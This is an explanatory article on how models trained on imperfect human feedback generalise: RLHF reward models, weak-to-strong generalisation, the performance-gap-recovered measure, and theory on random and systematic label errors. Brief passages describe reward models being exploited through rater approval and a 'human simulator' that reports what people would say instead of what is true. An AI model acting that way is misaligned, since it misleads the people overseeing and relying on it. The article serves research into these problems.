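# How models generalise from imperfect human feedback: familiar cases, novel cases, and performance above the labels

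## Three tasks for a model trained on human judgements, and how success is measured

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements of examples as the training signal. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for good output or measure quality directly, for instance when a summary must be faithful to its source or a reply must suit the person who asked. It became widely known through OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT, released in 2022, and remains a standard part of how companies build language models.

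Labellers are the people, or sometimes models, that supply the judgements. They judge only a small sample of the cases the trained model will handle, and some of their judgements are wrong. Training on these judgements can therefore have any of three aims. The first is *prediction on familiar cases*, where the model should match the labellers on other cases of the kind they judged. The second is *extrapolation to novel cases*, where it should judge well on cases of a different kind. The third is *improvement on the labels*, where it should be right more often than the labellers were. The same test score can indicate success at one aim and failure at another.

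### How human judgements train a model

Feedback can take several forms, including demonstrations, scores and preferences (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). In a demonstration, a person does the task and the model learns to imitate the result. The person must know how to do the task well, and imitation does not usually lead to performance far above the human level. In a comparison, the person only has to pick the better of two outputs. Someone who could not have repaired a program may still be able to see that it now runs. Comparisons have this advantage only when judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues explicitly assume is true for many tasks. One exception they give is a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to find unless it comes with an explanation.

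Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on people's comparisons of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

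The standard recipe for the reward model, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set out, turns differences in score into probabilities. If r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the scores of two answers a and b to a prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the choices people recorded, whether or not they chose well. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) also stress that the reward model learns from human approval, so a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly.

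The reward model also scores far more outputs than people do. Leike and colleagues note that reinforcement learning needs too many trials for a person to rate each one, so the reward model scores the rest. These outputs keep changing as the language model learns, so generalisation from human judgements begins during training, before release.

RLHF is now one of several methods used in the later stages of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training is used for much of what a program can't check, including style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

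### The three tasks and their criteria

Let x be a case, such as a question with a proposed answer. The labeller's verdict on x is h(x), and the model's verdict is m(x). The ground truth, y(x), is the correct verdict regardless of what the labeller said. Training cases come from a distribution P, and the cases the model judges later come from a distribution Q. Any difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift.

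Much of machine learning does not separate h from y. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment researchers, notes that the field typically assumes the training signal is correct. The list uses symbols similar to the ones here: R for a signal with systematic errors, such as the answers that fallible annotators judge correct, and R* for the answers that are correct.

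Prediction on familiar cases succeeds when m(x) = h(x) on a large share of new cases from P. Developers can easily measure this with a held-out test, in which they set aside some labelled cases before training and then count how often the trained model matches the labels. The test does not use the ground truth y, so it counts answers that reproduce the labeller's mistakes as correct.

Testing how well a model extrapolates to novel cases requires first choosing which verdicts it should predict, because no verdicts on those cases exist yet. The target could be the verdict the labeller would give if asked under the same conditions as before, or the one they would give after time to think, look things up and talk to others. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) takes the slower verdict as its target. Participants judged claims about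 quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and the truth of politicians' statements. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the study, people give better answers in both domains when they have more time to think and do research. A model that matches their first guesses would therefore miss some of their considered answers.

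However, reflection does not turn h into y. A labeller may study a long piece of code for a week and still miss its flaw. The reflective verdict is an idealised human judgement, and whether it is closer to the truth than the quick one depends on what the person can find out.

Transfer tests, which train a model on one kind of case and test it on another, are usually only a loose approximation of the "if asked" standard. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others in the same broad category, with three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. The datasets can differ in their prompts and response styles, and also in how annotators worked and what they preferred. If accuracy falls from one dataset to another, the model may have failed to apply the original labellers' judgement to the new cases, or it may have applied that judgement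 correctly but been tested against labellers who judge differently.

New cases can also differ from the training data by different amounts and in different ways. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with neural networks trained to recognise forks. A known fork in slightly different light is hardly novel. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines can interpolate to one with four, but has to extrapolate to one with two or six. A two-tined wooden fork seen from underneath, through a transparent table, differs from the training data in several ways at once. People might themselves be unsure whether a six-tined object is a fork, and then it is also unclear which answer from the model would count as a success.

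For improvement on the labels, the test falls on the cases where h(x) ≠ y(x). Correct answers there are not quite enough, since a model could gain them by contradicting the labeller everywhere. Suppose that the labels are wrong on a share e of cases, that the model is right on a share b of those, and that it is right on a share a of the rest. Its accuracy is then (1 − e)a + eb, against 1 − e for the labels, and it comes out ahead exactly when

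eb > (1 − e)(1 − a).

In words, the model must correct more mistakes than it adds. Checking this requires a source of y other than the labeller, such as an answer key, a panel of experts, or the result of running the code. Some judgements may have no such source. If "the warmer reply" just means the one people prefer, there is no further fact for the model to get right, and it can at best predict what they would prefer on reflection.

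### Novelty and the labeller's competence

A case may be familiar or novel, depending on the model's training data, and a given labeller may or may not be able to judge it. All four combinations occur among proposed changes to a program ("patches").

| | The labeller judges such cases well | The labeller often misjudges them |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | A short patch to a program whose patches fill the training data | A long patch to the same program, of a kind that the labeller has marked many times and often wrongly |
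| **Novel to the model** | A short patch in a programming language absent from the training data, which the labeller reads fluently | A million lines of intricate code, of a kind that nobody has labelled |

The remedies differ too. If the model fails because the cases are new, a developer can collect verdicts on them and train it again. But collecting more verdicts on the long patches from the same person would add more of the same mistakes.

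In practice the two difficulties often occur together. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of image and misreads scans from a different machine, or mislabels a rare disease outside her usual practice. Her labels get worse because these cases are unfamiliar to her. The paper therefore distinguishes three distributions: the cases the labeller learned from, the cases she labels for the model, and the cases the model is tested on.

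Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the title's term for one kind of success in the table's right-hand column, where a strong student becomes more accurate than the weak supervisor that labelled its training data. Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, separates this from the problem of novelty in a footnote to his post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He writes that generalisation from training to deployment is "quite different from weak-to-strong generalization", although similar techniques could apply to both.

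A developer can also avoid wrong labels by training the model only on easy cases, where labels are reliable, and then testing whether it performs well on hard ones. This is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*, and its drawback is that the hard cases are novel to the model. Anthropic suggests that it may be especially useful where labels on the hard cases would contain systematic errors, because training on those labels would reward the model for imitating the errors.

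### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 code patches, 800 short and 200 long, and a labeller marks each one as acceptable or not. The labeller is right on 95% of the short patches and 60% of the long ones. That makes 760 + 120 = 880 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 88%.

A model that copies the labeller perfectly agrees with the labels on every patch but is correct on only 88% of them. A model that is always correct agrees with the labels on only 88% of patches, the ones the labeller got right. A developer who has only the labels, and who keeps the model with the higher held-out score, will keep the copy, because the 120 patches on which the better model corrects the labeller are counted as mistakes.

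The mix might reverse once programmers start handing larger jobs to the system. With 200 short patches and 800 long ones, the labeller and the copy are both right on 190 + 480 = 670, so the copy's score on truth falls from 88% to 67%. Its agreement with the labeller is still 100%, so it has extrapolated perfectly by the "if asked" standard.

Overall accuracy can drop in this way even when every patch in the new mix is of a familiar type. It is an average weighted by how common each type is, so a change in proportions is enough to lower it. The developer could have foreseen the drop by measuring accuracy separately for short and long patches, provided that long patches in the new mix resemble those in the old one.

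### Random and systematic error

How much a model can improve on its labels depends heavily on the kind of errors they contain. *Random errors* are unrelated to the features of the case, as when a labeller's attention slips and they make a mistake that a colleague, or the same person on another day, would not have made. *Systematic errors* follow a pattern in the cases, as when a labeller approves any long patch that has tidy comments. Random errors average out over many labels, but systematic errors recur often enough for a model to learn them.

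Suppose that the labeller's 40 mistakes on short patches are random slips and that the 80 on long patches follow the tidy-comments pattern. A model that learns everything predictable about this labeller will reproduce the pattern but not the slips, which nothing in the patches predicts. The perfect copy above is an idealisation for the same reason. This model gets all 800 short patches and 120 of the 200 long ones right, so it scores 92%, four points more than the labeller, while understanding long patches no better. In the reversed mix, only 10 of the 330 mistakes are slips, and the same model scores 68% against the labeller's 67%.

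An error rate alone is not enough to tell whether labellers' mistakes are independent or shared. If every labeller is right on 60% of long patches, a majority vote among many of them would be right nearly every time if their errors were independent, but no more accurate than a single labeller if they were all wrong on the same 40%.

Carelessness, like lack of ability, can produce systematic errors. Casper and colleagues distinguish simple mistakes, which come from limited time, attention or care, from poor judgement on tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate, and they regard only the simple mistakes as fixable within RLHF. But they add that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For example, instructions to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can lead annotators to prefer evasive answers, and a model can learn that preference.

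Labels from a weaker model raise the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their weak labels as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Anthropic compares the worst case to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give the answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. A model that has learned, as a general rule, to report what a person would say instead of what is true is called a *human simulator*.

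### Performance gap recovered

When ground truth is available, researchers often express improvement over the labels as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). Burns and colleagues introduced the measure for experiments in which small models labelled training data for larger ones, up to GPT-4. It uses the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and the same strong model trained on ground truth, whose accuracy serves as the ceiling.

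PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling at 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

PGR doesn't show the size of the student's gain. Accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, although the student gained only one point. PGR also doesn't show how the student made its gain. Out of 100 cases, the student at 75% may have corrected 15 of the supervisor's mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and made 10 new ones. The difference would matter to a user who relied on the supervisor's correct answers.

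When the ceiling's accuracy is close to the supervisor's, PGR can take absurd values. Le and colleagues report 1537.5% for one reward model and −1315.4% for another, both on held-out cases from the model's training dataset. A gain of 1.23 percentage points over a gap of 0.08 points would give the first figure. They also report the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor for the training dataset and each unfamiliar dataset, because a gain on the training dataset may not transfer to the others. For example, one student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on that dataset and by 4.69 on a second, but fell 2.61 points short on a third.

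The source of the test cases also affects what a given PGR is evidence for. In the original definition, the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test cases all share one distribution, so PGR measures how much the student improves on its labels when the test cases are not novel. Jeon and colleagues instead trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, then had it label digitally corrupted ones for the student. The student ended up less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

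PGR also depends on what the experimenters count as ground truth. For a chess puzzle it is the solution, while in the reward-model experiments of Le and colleagues it is the preference label that came with the dataset. A high PGR in those experiments means that the student got better at predicting the recorded preferences, including any mistakes in them, but not necessarily that it got closer to the truth.

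Calculating PGR requires correct labels for the test cases and, to train the ceiling model, for the training cases. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such labels will be missing for tasks that people cannot evaluate, which are the tasks that motivated their experiments. Leike writes in his post that anyone who uses the method on such tasks is to some extent taking a "leap of faith on generalization".

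## Theory: when a learner can be more accurate than its labels

With enough labels, random errors cancel out almost regardless of the kind of model. A model avoids copying systematic errors only if something about its design, its earlier training or the data makes them hard to learn. The mathematics of random error is simple and well established, whereas most theorems about systematic error date from 2024 or later and need stronger assumptions.

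### Random error

Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer and that the labeller gives the wrong one with probability e, whatever the case. Let R be a model's true error rate, the share of cases on which it differs from the ground truth. The model disagrees with a label when the model is right and the label wrong, or the other way round. (If both are wrong, they agree, because there is only one wrong answer.) So

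disagreement with the labels = (1 − R)e + R(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)R.

As long as e is below one half, a model's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with its true error rate R, so the model that agrees best with the labels also has the fewest true errors. Random flips make this model harder to find because they multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels on 32% and 34% of cases, so a gap of five points becomes a gap of two.

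More labels can make up for this. The chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as large takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. The general factor is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 25 at e = 0.4 and 100 at e = 0.45. At e = 0.5 the labels contain no information.

The labeller in the worked example was right on 60% of long patches. If its errors were random, about 25 times as many labels would make up for them. But the labeller approves any long patch with tidy comments, so it is usually wrong about the faulty ones. More labels on those patches would only make a model more certain of the wrong answer. The error rate can vary from case to case without causing this problem, as long as the correct label is always more common than the wrong one and the model is flexible enough to learn it.

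### Pooling several labellers

Developers can also reduce random error by asking several people about the same case. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

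When labellers share only some of their mistakes, the overlap can be hard to notice. Suppose all the labellers misjudge the same 15% of cases and err independently on the rest, so that each is right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right 78.0% of the time, almost as often as if all their errors were independent. The gap grows as the developer hires more labellers, because the vote's accuracy can never rise above 85%, whereas with fully independent errors it would approach 100%.

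A majority vote also gives a careless labeller the same weight as a good one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's reliability without knowing any correct answers. It infers reliability from agreement and assumes conditional independence, as Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, note. This means that once the correct answer is fixed, one labeller's mistake tells you nothing about another's. A simplified version for yes-or-no questions shows why agreement is informative. If two labellers are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, then

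2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three labellers form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 66%, 58% and 54% of cases, the only solution with every labeller better than chance is that they are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The developer would then do better to follow the first labeller than to take a majority vote of the three, which would be right only 83.4% of the time.

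If two labellers share a misconception, however, the method treats their agreement as evidence of skill. Li and Cai describe the general obstacle for numerical answers. If every true value were higher by some amount and every labeller's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would not change. We can therefore learn from labels alone how the labellers' errors differ, but not what error they share.

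One person's reliability can also vary between cases. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) extended the usual model of human comparisons so that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where β depends on both the person and the pair. If a scores two points higher than b, the person has an 88% chance of preferring it when β = 1, as before, but only a 55% chance when β = 0.1. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four simulated labellers with different areas of expertise. Asking the most expert labeller about each pair, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and, with wide variation between runs, from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task.

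The researchers gave the program each labeller's true β, which a developer wouldn't know for real people. They also modelled ignorance as guessing. A simulated labeller with a low β chooses almost at random but still picks the better option slightly more than half the time, so no labeller in the experiment is reliably wrong.

### Imitating many weak players

A model that imitates many people can pool their judgements without an explicit vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data. They trained three neural networks to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, without a picture of the board or a statement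 of the rules.

Such a network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a setting called the *sampling temperature* determines how a program chooses among them. At temperature 1 it draws moves with exactly the learned probabilities. Near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of three blunders 20% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also chooses the best move 40% of the time, but near temperature 0 it almost always does. If half the players instead make the same blunder, the imitator near temperature 0 almost always makes that blunder too.

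Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 an ideal imitator of equally represented experts can't beat the best of them, since its performance is the average of theirs. They also prove that a low temperature is enough for the imitator to beat the best expert in two situations. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is right in one area and picks at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area. Both proofs assume that no wrong answer is popular.

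In the experiments, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at temperature 0.001. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where low temperature avoided a serious mistake. For the weakest network, the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

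The researchers suggest that the third network's training data had too little variety. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one is more than random slips. Moves did vary less in the data with the higher rating limits. But the team could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and varied moves are not necessarily independent mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their result shows that a model can remove errors, but gives no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

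### Correcting systematic errors through similar cases

When the labeller is a model or a fixed rule, its errors usually have no random part, so the calculation for random flips doesn't apply. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and leaves every other review unlabelled. A rave review that begins by complaining about the horrible trailer gets the wrong label every time the rule is applied.

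Lang and colleagues show that a student can still correct some of the rule's labels and handle reviews that the rule skipped. Their argument relies on a definition of neighbouring cases, such as a review and its paraphrases. The student has to be *robust*, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same verdict. The data must also satisfy *expansion*: for some constant c, any sizeable share p of the correctly labelled cases must have neighbours among more than a share cp of the mislabelled ones. A robust student that copies the supervisor's mistakes will then contradict many of its correct labels. If it calls the rave review negative, it has to call the paraphrases negative too, and many of those are correctly labelled positive.

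For a fully robust student the theorem gives a simple bound. Take all the labelled cases with the same correct answer, let α be the share that the supervisor mislabels, and let d be the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Then, as long as d is not too large,

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2).

With α = 0.20, d = 0.18 and c = 0.9, the student is wrong on at most 11% of these cases, compared with 20% for the supervisor. Without the expansion condition, we could only bound the student's error by d + α, or 38%.

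The theorem for unlabelled cases also requires them to have suitable numbers of both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours. In the best case, with c = 1, if the supervisor is wrong on 10% of the labelled cases and the student disagrees with it on 14% of them, the student's error rate on the unlabelled cases is at most (0.14 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 5%. This is extrapolation, since the student has seen no labels for these cases, but it is limited to cases close to labelled ones.

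Both results fail for a student that represents a review only by its word counts. Such a student can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match every label and learn nothing else. It isn't robust, because replacing "horrible" with "dreadful" would change its prediction.

Lang and colleagues did find improvement when they trained a simple classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained network that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. The estimated c was 0.85 for the negative reviews but only 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected the rule's errors where the theory predicted it would. The evidence comes from one dataset and one rule. Estimating c also required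 the correct labels, so a developer couldn't estimate it on a task where nobody knows the answers.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this analysis and traces expansion to "overlap" cases, which contain both a feature the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. For example, a review might contain the word "incredible" along with a subtler compliment. The supervisor labels the review positive because of the word, and the student can learn from that label what the compliment means.

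### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

For numerical predictions, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound that doesn't depend on neighbouring cases. It measures all errors as average squared differences:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

They call the disagreement the *misfit*. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

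The proof treats every possible prediction rule as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The rules that the student can represent form a region, and training takes the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that this region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which rearranges to the bound.

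A small example shows why the assumptions matter. If the correct answer is always 0 and the supervisor always answers 0.6, the supervisor's squared error is 0.36.

| Answers the student can give | What it learns to answer | Student's squared error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 or 1 (not convex) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Anything from 0.8 to 1 (excludes the truth) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
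| Anything from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Only the last student improves on its supervisor. Its error is 0.25, well below the bound of 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35.

The first two students disagree with their supervisor and are less accurate than it is, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a student has improved on its supervisor. The convexity assumption does hold when developers keep a pre-trained network fixed and train only a final linear layer, which is a common procedure.

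Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels. If the student's best possible error is ε and it has n labels, the bound grows by terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). With ε = 0.01, the first term is of order 0.1, which could cancel most of the 0.12 gain in the earlier example. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the approach to classification with cross-entropy, a standard training loss. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by considering mixtures of k student models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

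Li and Cai replace the inequality with an exact formula for a linear student whose training finds the closest rule it can represent:

gain = (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent) − (the part of the truth that it can't represent).

Both parts are averages of squared values. The student filters out the errors it can't represent and inherits the others in full. If it can represent the whole truth, the second term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, and the only difference is whether the student can represent the largest component of the error.

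A supervisor's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how useful its labels will be, and neither are unlabelled cases. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and identical weak labels but different correct labels. Training on the weak labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. A developer would need some correct labels to tell the two apart.

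### What pre-training contributes

In the film-review example, the student's advantage came from representations it already had. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies how training on weak labels could make use of such representations. In its setup, pre-training has given the student the small group of features a task involves, but not the right combination of them. The paper proves that training on a weak model's outputs can find the combination, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the small group, not the total number of input features. But the guaranteed precision is never better than the weak model's own. The theorem therefore explains how a student can learn a task efficiently from weak labels more than how it could become more accurate than those labels.

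Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that has to find one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. From a random starting point it makes no real progress, even with correct labels, and so it does worse than the weak supervisor. Pre-training can place it close enough to the truth for weak labels to help. If D is its distance from the truth, the pull towards the truth is at least

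μD² − φD,

where μ depends on the task and φ limits the supervisor's bias. This is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. Past that point the theorem no longer guarantees progress, and a more biased supervisor brings the point forward.

The proof covers only a small region around the correct direction, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three functions the researchers worked out. In simulations, students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of the open language models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different stages of pre-training. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged as pre-training progressed.

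In some mathematical models, a student can outperform its supervisor without pre-training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with random, fixed features, where the stronger network, the student, is the wider one. For one class of targets, and under an additional statistical assumption, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would then reduce the student's about a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

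### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in most training cases but isn't what makes the answer correct. Photographs of cows often show pasture and those of camels often show desert, so a model may learn to identify the animal by the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) ask what happens when the share of untypical cases, such as cows in a desert, differs between the supervisor's training data and the student's.

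Their formulas are simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

supervisor: p + s(t − l)²

student: 1 + s(u − l)²

Here l, u and t are the shares of untypical cases in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test. The number s measures how strongly typical and untypical cases differ, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses.

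With p = 2, s = 20 and a test in which half the cases are untypical, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 1 if untypical cases make up 40% of both training sets. If their share of the student's set falls to 10%, the student's error rises to 2.8, higher than the supervisor's, even with unlimited weak labels. Jeon and colleagues' experiment with corrupted photographs had a comparable mismatch, since the supervisor labelled images unlike those it had learned from.

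Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on four image datasets. When they trained the supervisor on skewed data, the student gained most from data with a similar skew, and balancing only the student's data reduced the gain. They recovered some of the lost gain by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident, using a loss function more tolerant of wrong labels. This raised average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings.

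The theory assumes that both models can represent the correct answer, and that the supervisor errs because its own training labels were few and noisy. It doesn't describe a supervisor who can't judge the cases at all.

### Flexible students and unlimited labels

In all these results, something prevents the student from reproducing its supervisor's errors exactly. It can be as ordinary as stopping training early, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves can filter out part of the supervisor's noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor and trains until it fits its labels. This student can still outperform its supervisor, because it can't copy the supervisor completely from a finite number of labels.

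Without any such obstacle, the gain disappears. Suppose a supervisor always gives the same label to the same case, and a student that can represent any rule trains on unlimited labels until it fits them. The student will then match the supervisor everywhere, mistakes included, so its misfit is zero and its accuracy is the same as the supervisor's. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises the recent theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data makes correction possible. Experiments with weak models, covered later, have measured the early stages of this process as overfitting to weak labels.

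Human labels also contain random slips, and a fully flexible student would still average those out, as the model in the worked example did.

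## Theory: why human judgements leave several rules open

Labels determine the answers only for the cases they cover, even when every label is correct. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe every case, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and that labellers have judged 1,000 of them without a mistake. A rule can match all 1,000 labels and still give either answer on each of the other 24 cases, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the labels. On any one of the 24 cases, half of these rules give yes and half give no. Which of them a model learns therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as a preference for simple rules or the representations the model acquired in pre-training.

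More labels narrow the choice of rule only if they cover cases where the remaining rules disagree. Suppose all the patches in the earlier example are written in Python. Then "approve patches that work" and "approve patches that work and are in Python" fit the labels equally well. Labelling another thousand Python patches would not distinguish the two rules, but labelling one working patch in another language would.

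### A bound on error in new cases

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, work out when good performance on one distribution carries over to another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from some users' email and now has to serve a new user. For any rule h that the learner could choose, they prove that

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½d + λ,

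with P for training cases and Q for new ones, as before.

The error on P is the share of ordinary cases that h gets wrong, which a held-out test can estimate. The distance d depends on the rules available to the learner as well as on the cases. The term ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of available rules, between how often the two rules disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. If P and Q differ only in something that no available rule responds to, d is zero.

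The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single available rule achieves. When λ is large, no available rule does well on both distributions, and training on P alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for Q.

Suppose h is wrong on 4% of cases from P, ½d is 20 percentage points, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of P and 2% of Q. On P, h and the joint rule can disagree on at most 4 + 1 = 5% of cases. On Q, they can disagree on at most 5 + 20 = 25%. The joint rule is wrong on 2% of Q, so h is wrong on at most 25 + 2 = 27% of Q, and may do much better.

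A developer can estimate d without any labels by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. The estimate needs a correction for chance variation in the samples. For a fairly simple class of rules, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution, the correction is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. For large neural networks it can exceed 100 percentage points, which makes the bound uninformative.

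We cannot determine λ from unlabelled cases, because it depends on the correct answers to the new cases and on whose answers count as correct. λ may be small if the aim is to predict what the labeller would say about the new cases, but it grows if the aim is the truth and the labeller makes systematic errors. For example, if the labeller wrongly approves tidy long patches, no rule can both match the training labels and be right about new patches of that kind.

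Developers often respond to a distribution shift by reweighting the training cases. Each case x gets a weight of Q(x)/P(x), its frequency among the new cases divided by its frequency in training. If patches go from 80% short to 80% long, a short patch gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a long one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted training set then has the same mix as the new cases.

Mohri's lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning* give the two conditions for this kind of correction: every case that can occur under Q can also occur under P, and the correct labelling rule is the same for both. A patch in a language absent from the training data has P(x) = 0. No training patch can represent it, however heavily the developer weights that training patch, and calculating the weight for the missing case would mean dividing by zero.

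Cases that are merely rare in training cause a milder version of the same problem. If a kind of patch makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and 50% of the new one, a set of 1,000 training patches will contain about one example. That example gets a weight of 500, so a single human judgement carries about half the total weight in training. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. Giving long patches a weight of 4 gives the tidy-comments pattern four times as much influence.

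### Telling mistakes from preferences

Patches have a ground truth, which is whether the program works. But when a developer wants a model to learn what people value, the only evidence may be people's behaviour, which includes their mistakes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates this difficulty by removing the practical obstacles. In his "easy goal inference problem", the developer has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thinks the problem remains wide open even in this form.

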